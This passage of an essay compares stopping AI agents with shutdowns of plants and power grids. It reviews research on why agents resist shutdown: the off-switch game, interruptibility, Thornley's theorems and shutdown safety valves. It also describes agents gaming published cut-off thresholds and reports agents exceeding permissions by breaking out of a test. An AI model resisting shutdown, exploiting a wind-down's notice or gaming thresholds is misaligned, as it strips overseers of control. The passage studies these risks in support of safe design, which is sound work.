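For each item *i* on such a list, the hospital needs to know how long it can be left before it causes harm, *g_i*, and how long the staff would take to notice and fix it, *h_i*. An abrupt stop is safe if *h_i* is less than *g_i* for every item. If one pharmacist has to deal with all of them, she also needs enough time to handle them one after another. At Nantes, *g* was about an hour, and *h* had no upper limit because nobody knew that the brakes were losing air.

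### Where the comparison fails

Most software has no equivalent of the heat, pressure or steep slope that can make a stopped plant or train dangerous. A half-written report, for example, does not get worse if it is left over a weekend. Database engineers also solved much of the interruption problem decades ago with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the power fails partway through a transaction, the database discards the partial work when it restarts.

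Immediately stopping an agent that drafts documents, or writes code in its own copy of a project, therefore does little harm, and there is seldom a good safety reason to let it finish. The danger usually lies in whatever the agent was connected to. A transaction can keep the hospital's own records consistent, but it can't retract an email or make a wholesaler wait. Perez also notes that many agents now in use lack transactional safeguards or any way to roll back what they have done.

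In another respect, the plant engineers have the easier job, because they can use physics to predict what a stopped reactor will do. Yoshida expects calculations of decay heat to be off by only about 10%, even long after shutdown. There is no equation for predicting what an agent will have left undone, which may change from one minute to the next.

### How to test an abrupt stop

The hospital therefore has to find out by experiment. The National Academies describe the usual sequence in safety engineering: identify the hazards, assess their likelihood and consequences, choose safeguards, write down what the system must achieve, and check that it does. For the purchasing agent, the requirement might be that it can lose all its access at any moment and stay off for 12 hours without a patient missing a dose or the hospital paying a bill twice. During that time, staff would only follow their normal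 routine and respond to alarms.

To check this, testers would run the agent on a copy of the hospital's systems with a simulated wholesaler, cut it off mid-task, run the clock forward 12 hours and see what had gone wrong. They would have to repeat this many times, making the cut at random moments. If 300 such cuts caused no harm, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such cuts would cause harm.

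Tests that cut the agent off at random times can still miss a brief danger. Suppose that in every ten minutes there are two seconds when the agent has marked a drug as ordered but hasn't yet sent the order. A random cut has a 1 in 300 chance of landing in that gap, so 300 such cuts would all miss it more than a third of the time. Testers can find it much sooner by cutting the agent off after each action.

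They should also remove anything else that might be keeping the system safe, which the driver at Nantes failed to do when he tested his hand brakes. They should switch off any other agents that might tidy up, give the pharmacist no warning, and repeat some of the cuts with the hospital's network down. Then they should restart the agent and check that it doesn't send the night's orders again. Because the engineer will probably stop the real agent when it is behaving oddly, some runs should begin with a forged supplier half set up and several strange orders in the queue.

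If the agent passes, the engineer can cut it off whatever it is doing. If it fails only because an order could be left half placed, a short controlled stop, like a category 1 stop for machines, is enough and takes only a few seconds longer. If it fails because something needs continuous attention, such as a freezer's temperature, a person or another system has to take over the controls before the agent loses them.

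## Whether a sudden stop spreads: load shedding on power grids

The hospital learns from tests like these what happens when its own agent stops and everyone else carries on. But suppose 300 hospitals run purchasing agents on the same company's model, each with a fallback that has passed its test, and the company switches the model off at 2 a.m. In each hospital a pharmacist picks up the printed list and phones the wholesaler, whose night desk can take 40 orders an hour. The last caller gets through seven and a half hours later, long after the morning vans have left.

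People who favour winding down in stages often worry that when many other systems depend on one system, losing it all at once can bring them down too. Power grids are the best source of evidence on this, because grid operators sometimes deliberately disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is known as load shedding. Load shedding cuts demand in stages on a huge scale, and investigators have reconstructed events, sometimes to the millisecond, to explain why it succeeded or failed.

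### Why a grid slows down

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment, because the wires store almost none. On a conventional grid, most of the electricity comes from heavy generators that all turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When a power station drops out, customers go on drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators. This slows them down, so the frequency falls.

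How fast it falls depends on the grid's inertia constant, *H*. This is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply the whole load from the energy of their own motion. If the power deficit is a share *p* of the load and the nominal frequency is *f*₀, then

rate of change of frequency = (*p* × *f*₀) / (2*H*)

The factor of 2 comes from the fact that a spinning machine's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its speed loses about 2% of its energy.

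If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly loses 10% of the power it needs, its frequency falls by 0.1 × 50 / 8 = 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing else responds, it reaches 49.0 Hz in 1.6 seconds and 47.5 Hz in 4 seconds. Below 47.5 Hz, Spanish rules no longer require power stations to stay connected. Stations that disconnect to protect themselves enlarge the deficit, so the remaining ones slow down faster. Other stations usually slow the fall by raising their output, but an engineer who needs five seconds to read an alarm may still act too late.

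Now suppose that automatic switches disconnect 5% of the load when the frequency falls below 49.0 Hz and another 5% when it falls below 48.8 Hz, and that each switch takes a tenth of a second to act.

| Time after the loss | Frequency | Load shed so far | Rate of fall from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50.00 Hz | None | 0.625 Hz per second |
| 1.7 seconds | 48.94 Hz | 5% | 0.31 Hz per second |
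| 2.2 seconds | 48.77 Hz | 10% | Zero |

Disconnecting the first block of load halves how fast the frequency falls, which leaves more time to disconnect the second. Once 10% of the load is disconnected, supply and demand match again, and the other nine in ten customers never lose power. The frequency stays at about 48.8 Hz until operators find more supply.

The same two blocks would not save the grid from a much bigger loss. A 40% deficit would drive the frequency down by 2.5 Hz per second, past 49.0 Hz in under half a second and past 47.5 Hz in one second. Shedding 10% of the load would still leave a 30% deficit. The frequency also falls faster when inertia is lower, and halving *H* doubles the rate. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how large a loss their stages should handle, and how quickly.

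### Automatic shedding and ordered outages

The automatic switches are relays in local substations. Each relay measures the grid's frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the frequency falls below a preset value. It does this without instructions from a person or a control room.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability rules for the continent's grids. In its *PRC-006-5 — Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the stated purpose of load-shedding schemes is to stop a falling frequency, help it recover, and preserve the system as a last resort. *PRC-006-NPCC-2*, a version for the north-east, sets the frequency thresholds, operating times and amounts of load in tables. It also requires a scheme for each area that planners think might separate into an electrical island, because relays in neighbouring areas can't help an island. An earlier version, *Standard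 PRC-006-NPCC-1 Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2012), required relays to wait at least 100 milliseconds before acting, or 200 in Québec. The wait keeps a momentary disturbance from cutting off a town, but a frequency falling at 0.625 Hz per second drops about another 0.06 Hz in 100 milliseconds.

In Europe the main rule is *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017). The draft annex in the European Commission's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016) sets the start of mandatory shedding in continental Europe at 49 Hz, with 5% of the load. Ireland, which has a smaller grid, starts at 48.85 Hz with 6%. Energy storage plants that are drawing power must switch to generating or disconnect before any ordinary customers are cut off. In Spain, hydroelectric plants that are pumping water are disconnected first, starting at 49.5 Hz, and customers follow in six steps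 between 49 and 48 Hz. A pumping plant can refill its reservoir later, so disconnecting it does little harm even if it proves unnecessary.

Engineers choose which circuits to disconnect long before any emergency, so they can leave out those that supply hospitals, for example. A relay disconnects everyone on its circuit, so leaving out a hospital's circuit usually keeps the power on for its neighbours as well.

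When a shortage develops over minutes or hours, operators can order rotating outages instead. The grid operator tells local utilities how much load to drop, and they switch districts off in turn so that none goes without power for too long. Unlike a relay, operators can adjust the total as conditions change.

Protecting some customers from rotating outages means longer outages for everyone else. If utilities have to shed a share *s* of the load and a share *q* is protected, they must keep *s*/(1 − *q*) of the unprotected load switched off at any moment. If they shed 30% and half of the load is protected, an unprotected household is without power 60% of the time, or more than 14 hours a day. If 70% is protected, rotation is impossible because the other 30% must stay off until the shedding ends.

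### Shedding too late in Ohio, and just in time in Texas

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what can happen when a small part of the load is not cut in time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the outage affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of load, across eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

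The blackout started around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio, where high-voltage lines sagged into trees and failed one after another. The local utility's alarm software had stopped working, and its operators didn't realise how heavily the remaining lines were loaded. The task force concluded in its 2004 final report that the blackout could have been averted if operators had shed 1,500 MW in that area, about a fortieth of the load eventually lost, before another important line failed shortly after four o'clock.

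Automatic load shedding triggered by low frequency could not protect Ohio in time, because frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, and it stayed close to normal across the eastern grid while the lines around Cleveland were overloading. The decision to shed load was therefore left to operators who did not know they had to make it. The task force also recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved rules from lawsuits and retaliation, because an operator who blacks out a city to prevent something worse will find it hard to prove afterwards that the cut was needed.

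In Texas in February 2021, operators did act in time. Severe cold had disabled power stations across the state. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by NERC and the US energy regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), found that the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out of service for over two days. That was nearly half of the grid's record winter demand.

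Early on 15 February, ERCOT began ordering rotating outages. Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather* records that the grid's frequency fell as low as 59.3 Hz and stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. ERCOT said the grid, which served 26 million people, would have collapsed if the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes.

ERCOT eventually ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding, which FERC describes as the largest manually controlled load shedding in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and the orders remained in force for 70.5 hours. People in unheated homes suffered badly, but a collapse would have cut off everyone and left operators to restart the whole grid in freezing weather. Texas is good evidence that a partial cut can save a shared system, and that people can order one when they have minutes to act. On the example grid, which reached 47.5 Hz in four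 seconds, operators would not have had time.

The Texas outages also made the shortage worse. Gas-fired power stations need gas, and many of the facilities that produce and process it run on electricity. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by an association of Minnesota utilities, notes that ERCOT did not expect its rolling blackouts to shut down any of these facilities. The blackouts did cut power to some. How much gas Texas lost as a result is unknown, because many of them had not been identified as critical.

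When utilities choose which customers to protect from power cuts, they have to ask which ones keep the grid running as well as who would suffer most. If they considered only suffering, they would protect hospitals but not gas compressors, and a cut meant to reduce the shortage could also reduce the supply of electricity.

### Spain and Portugal: the shedding that worked and didn't help

On 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed even though automatic load shedding had operated. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate, and its report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), calls the blackout the most severe on the European system in over 20 years. It was also the first in Europe caused by a wave of excessive voltage.

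Voltage, unlike frequency, responds to reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the equipment and the wires of an alternating-current grid without doing any work. Lightly loaded lines and underground cables tend to produce reactive power, while motors and heavily loaded lines absorb it. Many power stations can do either. When the grid produces more than its equipment absorbs, the voltage rises.

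At 12:03 and again at 12:19, the power flowing across the grid had started to swing back and forth. The operator, Red Eléctrica, calmed these oscillations by connecting more lines and cutting exports to France and Portugal, which left the lines more lightly loaded. The swings had also lowered the voltage, so Red Eléctrica switched off some of its shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Each step made sense at the time, but together they left the grid more exposed to high voltage half an hour later.

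At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW of mostly renewable generation. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the voltage on the main grid there was below 418 kilovolts (kV), well within the Spanish limit of 435 kV. The plants behind that transformer had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose to 424 kV when they were disconnected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists the next big losses as 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Each loss raised the voltage further, and the higher voltage tripped more plants.

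Disconnecting when the voltage gets too high is a good fail-safe for a solar farm's owner because it protects the equipment. But each disconnection made the next one on the grid more likely. Spanish rules therefore limit when a generator may disconnect to protect itself. It must stay connected at 440 kV for at least an hour, and through brief peaks of up to 480 kV.

Red Eléctrica considers several of the early trips improper, including the one at Granada. It had a stake in the answer, because it had started the afternoon with fewer large thermal power stations running than on any other day that year, and it relies on those stations to control voltage. The committee behind the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) was more cautious. It found the Granada data compatible with an early trip, but the owner's and the operator's voltage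 figures disagreed. For some other plants, it could not determine whether the voltage had passed the limit before they tripped.

Losing so much generation also made the frequency fall, and the shedding scheme started at 12:33:20. The relays disconnected the pumps first, then customers. The government's committee counted 2,037 MW of pumps, while Red Eléctrica's figures add up to nearly 2,600 MW. The frequency fell from 49.5 Hz to 48.0 Hz in under two seconds, passing all six thresholds for disconnecting customers. INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute, found that it fell at more than 1.5 Hz per second in Portugal. Disconnecting the last block seems to have slowed the fall for about half a second. Then more generators tripped, with voltages as high as 465 kV at one connection point, and the grid collapsed at about 12:33:24, which was 27 seconds after the first trip at Granada.

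### Why disconnecting customers can raise the voltage

When a relay cuts off a district, the grid has less power to supply, which helps the frequency. But the grid also loses motors that were absorbing reactive power, and the lines to the district, now lightly loaded, absorb less of it and may start producing it. Both effects raise the voltage. This usually matters little, because most grids that are short of power can tolerate a modest rise. In Spain the voltage was already far too high, so each block of shedding helped the frequency but made the overvoltage worse.

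In a Cambridge lecture, Bialek (2026) describes the resulting loop. Load shedding raised the voltage, which tripped more generators. The frequency then fell further and set off more shedding. Red Eléctrica adds that the voltage problem had been worst in the south until the shedding carried it north.

More than 2,000 MW of generation had gone before the first pump switched off, and the plants were tripping because of voltage, so the evidence does not establish that load shedding caused the blackout. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reports that the government's committee found only that the shedding may have added to the rise in voltage. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the shedding could not stop the collapse because excessive voltage was driving it. That finding is much better supported, and it is enough to show the weakness in the scheme, which was that its relays acted on frequency and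 could not bring the voltage down.

The government's committee thought it highly probable that the cascade would have happened even with more inertia, because the voltage would have kept tripping generators while the frequency fell more slowly. The Spanish grid's inertia constant was 2.3 seconds, already above the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends. Extra time helps only if a person or an automatic system is ready to use it on the right problem, which here was the voltage.

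Spain had equipment that could have absorbed the reactive power. But at 12:32 only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to connect the rest by hand, which took longer than they had. Red Eléctrica had also called for another gas-fired power station to help control the voltage, but it wasn't due to be ready until 14:00, almost an hour and a half after the blackout.

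The rules for classifying incidents had a similar gap. According to an excerpt of the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. European rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the excessive voltage that brought down Spain's whole grid did not qualify as one. The panel now wants operators to update their emergency plans for fast voltage changes. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, a review by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), likewise urges grid operators to check that such plans are adequate.

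A fixed setting also did some harm. One of the links to France, a direct-current cable, was set to export 1,000 MW, and it kept exporting that amount while Spain was running out of power. The committee thought a more flexible setting would have slowed the fall in frequency, though it probably would not have prevented the collapse.

One set of sudden cuts did help. The lines to Morocco tripped, and a second later, as Spain's frequency fell away from the rest of Europe's, protective relays opened the alternating-current lines to France. France kept its power, apart from a small area near the Spanish border, and both neighbours could then help Spain restart. These disconnections are fair evidence for the immediate stop. They contained the failure because they separated a failing grid from healthy ones, whereas the cuts that spread it removed something the rest of the grid needed.

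### Withdrawing an AI service from many customers

When a company withdraws a model from everyone at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026, its customers are like a grid that has lost a large power station. Their work moves to whatever else can do it, which may not have enough spare capacity.

Suppose two AI companies each handle 10,000 requests a second and can each manage 12,000. One withdraws its model, and its customers' software switches automatically to the other. The second company now receives 20,000 requests a second, and programs that resend failed requests would add more. If it fails under that load, neither company's customers have a working model. The second company can safely accept only 2,000 extra requests a second, so four-fifths of the displaced work has to wait, and someone has to decide beforehand which requests those will be.

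A power grid protects critical customers by keeping them connected the longest, which works because the electricity that still reaches them is good. Critical users of an AI model should also come first, but if the model is unsafe, keeping them connected the longest exposes them to it the longest, as happens to the exempted customers in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario.

The company should therefore move its critical customers to a fallback first, such as an earlier model that it has tested for the same fault, with computing power reserved for them. It can cut off everyone else without a replacement. This stages the shutdown by who gets the fallback. If the company has prepared everything in advance, it can complete both steps within the same minute, so the unsafe model runs hardly longer than it would in an immediate stop.

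If no safe replacement exists, some customers might be better off with a restricted version of the suspect model for an hour than with nothing, as long as a person approves each action. Others would not, such as a hospital whose agent may be sending money to thieves. The company can't work out which option suits each of thousands of customers during an emergency, so it needs to ask them when they sign up.

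Most customers will claim to be critical, but as with rotating outages, a reserve that can carry a fifth of the traffic can't protect half of it. The company could ask customers to show what would happen to people if the service stopped for 12 hours. It could also charge for a place on the list to discourage casual claims, with exceptions for public services that can't pay. The company should also check whether its own response depends on the model, as power plants depend on gas compressors that need electricity. If the engineers investigating the fault use the same model to search their logs, or if the on-call paging service runs on it, a cut could disable the response.

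The company also has to choose what sets off each cut, and the right trigger depends on the problem.

| Problem | What to measure | A cut that helps | A cut that can make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few computers for the demand | How long requests wait | Pausing users who can wait | Sending everyone to a backup that is nearly full |
| A few customers misusing the model | Suspicious requests per account | Suspending those accounts | Blocking new customers while the misuse continues |
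| The model itself misbehaving | Failed checks on what it does | Replacing or stopping the model | Keeping it running for critical users only |

A company that built its emergency plan around overload would have something like Spain's frequency relays. If it learned that the model was misbehaving, it might cut off its free users and keep serving the hospitals. Load would fall as planned and its dashboards would show shorter waiting times, but the danger from the model's misbehavior would remain.

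Customers can reduce the risk of a cascade. Solar farms that disconnected at the first sign of high voltage made Spain's problem worse, and software that switches providers after one failed request could similarly overload the next provider. A program with no urgent work could wait a random time, up to a few minutes, before switching. Waiting is sensible during an ordinary outage, but a customer who has been told that the model is dangerous should stop sending it work immediately.

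Service also needs to return in stages. Spain's operators rebuilt their grid from several small islands, adding generation and customers a little at a time and joining the islands once they were stable. They had restored almost all supply by seven the next morning. An AI company that readmitted 300 hospitals at once would receive a night's worth of delayed orders along with the morning's, and pharmacists would already have placed some of the delayed orders by phone.

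How much of this has to be automatic depends on how fast the failure spreads. ERCOT's staff had minutes to choose the size of each cut. Spain's frequency fell through every threshold for disconnecting customers in under two seconds, too fast for a manager to approve six steps. Orders from 300 pharmacies would pile up over an hour, leaving people time to decide. Software that switches providers by itself could overload the second company within seconds, so the limit on how many displaced customers that company accepts has to be set beforehand.

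### Load that does not resist

Grid operators can measure frequency anywhere on the grid with a cheap relay, and how fast it falls indicates roughly how much power is missing. An AI company has no comparable measure of how unsafe a model is. Even with frequency to work from, Spain's load-shedding scheme failed because the danger was something frequency doesn't measure. A company relying on customer complaints or on another model's judgement has more reason to doubt that it is responding to the right problem.

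A more important difference is that electrical equipment can't act to avoid losing power, so NERC and the EU can publish their thresholds. Customers of an AI company can use published thresholds to avoid being cut off. A fraudster whose account is suspended may open another, and a business that fears a cut may split its requests among several accounts so that some keep working.

The agent may also react. If access to payments is removed after three refused transactions, a capable agent that has learned the rule can stop at two, or pay the new supplier before attempting anything else. Grid operators who cut 5% of the load can rely on the other 95% not to change its behaviour to avoid the next cut.

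## When delay can be exploited

A half-hour wind-down does the hospital little harm if the purchasing agent is merely confused, but a hostile agent could use that time to empty the hospital's accounts. "Hostile" here covers an agent whose own aims have gone wrong, an agent that a fraudster is steering with forged emails, and any fault that is just as destructive. Knight Capital's router, for example, had no aims but lost about $10 million a minute.

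### A break-even probability

Let *S* be the cost of an immediate stop, *W* the cost of a wind-down, *H* the harm a hostile agent could do during the wind-down, and *p* the probability that the agent is hostile. An immediate stop costs *S* whether or not the suspicion is right. A wind-down costs *W* for certain and a further *H* if the agent is hostile, which comes to *W* + *pH* on average. The engineer should therefore stop the agent at once when

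*p* > (*S* − *W*)/*H*

The figures below are illustrative. An immediate stop costs the hospital $200,000 in emergency deliveries, postponed operations and extra staff. A wind-down in three ten-minute stages costs $20,000. A hostile agent could do $60,000 of harm per minute while it can pay new suppliers, $10,000 while it can order only from approved suppliers, $1,000 while it can only draft orders, and none once it can only read. These rates are far higher than those in the hospital's two-hour plan because here nobody has capped the agent's spending.

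| When the agent loses the power to pay new suppliers | Harm in each stage | *H* | Stop at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | $600,000, $600,000, $600,000 | $1.8 million | 10% |
| After the first stage | $600,000, $100,000, $10,000 | $710,000 | About 25% |
| At minute zero | $100,000, $10,000, $0 | $110,000 | Never |

The order of the steps can determine which option is better. If the agent can pay new suppliers throughout the wind-down, a one-in-ten chance that it is hostile is enough to justify stopping it at once. Removing that permission at minute zero makes the wind-down cheaper at any *p*, because even an agent certain to be hostile would then cost the hospital a total of $130,000, compared with $200,000 for an immediate stop.

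Taken literally, the last row means that the engineer should let an agent she knows is hostile keep ordering for another ten minutes. That row assumes the agent can't exceed its permissions, but OpenAI's agents did so when they broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hostile agent exceeds its permissions during the wind-down and causes $20 million of harm, perhaps by stealing patient records. That adds $1 million to *H*, raising it to $1.11 million, and lowers the break-even to about 16%.

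A much smaller chance of disaster would still matter. The wind-down is the better choice at every *p* only if *H* is below $180,000, which requires the chance of a $20 million disaster to be below 0.35%. If the chance is higher, an engineer who is certain that the agent is hostile should stop it at once.

*H* includes only the risk that the delay adds. If an immediate stop would still leave a 2% chance of the same disaster, because it doesn't stop everything the agent has started, the wind-down adds three percentage points of risk instead of five. *H* is then $710,000, and the break-even is back to about 25%.

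A fallback changes the answer more than any of this. If a script can take over the restocking, an immediate stop might cost $30,000 instead of $200,000. At that cost, and given the risk of a $20 million disaster, the engineer should stop the agent at once if she thinks there is even a 1% chance that it is hostile.

The formula compares averages, so it treats a 5% chance of losing $20 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. A hospital that could not survive a $20 million loss should stop sooner than the formula suggests. Its managers should decide separately how much risk to patients they will accept, because putting deaths and late deliveries into the same sum hides how they are weighing one against the other.

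### Why an agent might act against a stop

An agent can't finish its task once someone switches it off, so staying on is useful for a wide range of tasks. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument holds even if the agent has no feelings or fear of death. When theorists write that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another, they mean only that its choices follow a certain pattern.

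*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the incentive as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know exactly what would. It is considering an action worth *U* to her. It can act without asking; it can propose the action and wait, which lets her switch it off; or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is never worse for the robot than acting without asking.

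The purchasing agent could face the same choice over a new supplier. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that the supplier is genuine. Paying a genuine supplier would gain the hospital $10,000, and paying a fraud would lose it $30,000. Paying without asking is then worth 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $30,000, or $2,000 on average. Asking an engineer who never makes mistakes is worth $8,000 on average, because she stops every payment to a fraud.

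Real engineers make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e* for either kind of supplier, asking is worth $8,000 − $14,000*e*. The agent still does better by asking unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. But an agent that is 99% sure of the supplier does better by bypassing her if she is wrong more than about 3% of the time, and a completely certain agent has a reason to bypass anyone who is ever wrong.

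Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend giving AI systems some uncertainty about their objectives. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too sure of its objectives has less reason to let a fallible human switch it off, while one that is too unsure defers so much that it is of little use.

The result also depends on the switch-off being evidence that the robot's plan was bad, as it is when a human who understands the situation makes the decision. A random switch-off provides no such evidence, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to it. A wind-down that ends automatically at four o'clock falls somewhere in between. The engineer's decision to start it is evidence that something is wrong, but the final stop comes whether or not the agent's latest orders are good. None of this reasoning would restrain an agent working for a fraudster,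 because that agent isn't trying to benefit the hospital.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot loses its reward each time, so it has more incentive to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the outdoor work done first.

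Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is its new situation, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over every action *a*′ it could take next. An operator may force the robot to do something else, but the formula still uses the best action available, so the interruption doesn't count against the outdoor work. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, including a forced one, and so can learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa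 fixes this.

Their guarantee covers only what happens after unlimited practice. During that practice, the stop must sometimes fail so that the robot can explore, though it fails less and less often. A hospital could allow that in a simulation but not with a live agent. Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether every learning method could be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for AI safety problems, lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Developers commonly use methods from this family to train language models.

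Orseau and Armstrong left the problem of stopping an agent with advance notice for later work. Their examples include a robot that its operators interrupt at 2 a.m. every night and one that they warn beforehand. In both cases, the operators want the robot to accept the stop and also prepare its current tasks for it. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this "may require a completely different solution". A staged wind-down also requires the agent to both accept the stop and prepare for it if it relies on the agent to finish its orders and hand over a list.

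### Thornley's theorems and the value of notice

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that has finished training and has a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. His First Theorem is, roughly, that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly.

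An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but the Second Theorem suggests that such an agent would be hard to make useful. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Its run may be short or long, and either may yield zero to five facts, which makes 36 possible pairs of one short run and one long run. If its preferences are complete and consistent, the agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so has a preference about the button.

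It would be reassuring if tampering with the button simply took too much time and effort to be worthwhile. The Third Theorem removes much of that comfort. Thornley calls an agent minimally patient if it will sometimes give up an amount *e* of success now for a larger gain later. Imagine three futures for such an agent:

- A: it gives up *e* now, stays on, and gets the larger gain later.
- B: it carries on as normal and stays on.
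- C: it carries on as normal until someone shuts it down.

A patient agent prefers A to B. If it also prefers B to C, consistency requires it to prefer A to C, so it will give up some success now to avoid a shutdown later. The more patient it is, the more success it will give up. Developers can't easily avoid this by building impatient agents, because any long job requires patience.

A patient agent could exploit the notice that a wind-down gives, which is a reason to keep the timetable where the agent can't read it. The agent will still find out soon, when its first request is refused, so the first step should remove everything it could use to do serious harm or obstruct the later steps. The wind-down also shouldn't need the agent's help. For instance, the engineer can get the list of outstanding orders from the wholesaler instead of asking the agent to write one.

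Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theory needs many more assumptions before it can support fears of a catastrophe. One of an agent's goals could be respect for people's wishes, which might outweigh any benefit from staying on. The First Theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something revolting it has found but drops it when he asks. Designers might similarly give an agent preferences that depend on instructions.

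Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering. He doubts that anyone can currently be confident this has worked, because developers understand too little about how AI systems work to know whether the dislike is strong and general enough. Thorstad also worries that some of the proposed solutions make AI systems considerably worse at their jobs.

If an agent loses a million points for ignoring a stop command, it still has reason to ignore the command when finishing its task is worth two million. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) look for conditions under which an agent would neither block nor cause its own shutdown. As Perez explains their result, the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so designers would have to rank the stop command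 above every other goal. Even then, this works only if the systems around the agent can cope when it stops.

In experiments, some leading models have resisted shutdown under some conditions, though Thorstad reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance, in some cases to zero. Perez reviews this research and mentions no experiment comparing a staged wind-down with an immediate stop. The idea that notice helps a hostile agent is therefore theoretical, and the 5% in the hospital's calculation is a guess. Researchers could replace that figure with a measurement by running the same agents many times in a simulated hospital, stopping them immediately in some runs and in stages in others. They could then compare the harm from the agents with the harm from missing drugs.

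### A system whose goal is to be shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, would reverse the incentive by giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, with its useful work as a secondary goal. He develops an idea that Goldstein and Robinson, among others, had already explored. A system too weak to shut itself down would do the work, while one strong enough to escape its containment would switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

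The containment consists of two sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, one inside the other. Developers make the outer one as strong as they can. They deliberately make the inner one weak enough that a system with any ability that would worry them could escape it, and they put a simple shutdown button just outside it. For example, if they are worried about the system gaining unrestricted web access, they can create a web page that shuts the system down after a single visit, and tell the system about the page. As soon as the system could reach the web, it would have an easy way to achieve its main goal of being shut down.

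Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous system, mainly to show how much it has to assume:

- For every dangerous ability, some weaker level of ability is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system at that weaker level before they try anything stronger.
- That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

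The first condition requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability. A sudden jump in ability would violate the second. The third brings back the problem of delay, because a system whose goal is to be shut down may still delay pressing the button. It might first make large changes in the world to ensure its plan succeeds, or create other AI systems to check that it stays off. If its training has also taught it to complete every task it receives, it might finish its work by the quickest available means before shutting down.

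The last condition is that developers do not strengthen the inner sandbox just to keep the system from switching itself off. A company whose product keeps shutting down could do this, and might make the product dangerously capable that way. Perez singles out this assumption as one that no engineer can guarantee.

The scheme also lets the system determine when it stops. Conitzer imagines people relying heavily on a powerful AI system that, after a long time, works out how to shut itself down. They might be able to go back to a slightly weaker version. But if the system succeeded because of some change in the world, such as a widely published discovery, the older versions might shut themselves down too. A hospital that used such a system would need a fallback that could take over at any moment, without help from the system it replaced.

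### Attacks on the stop itself

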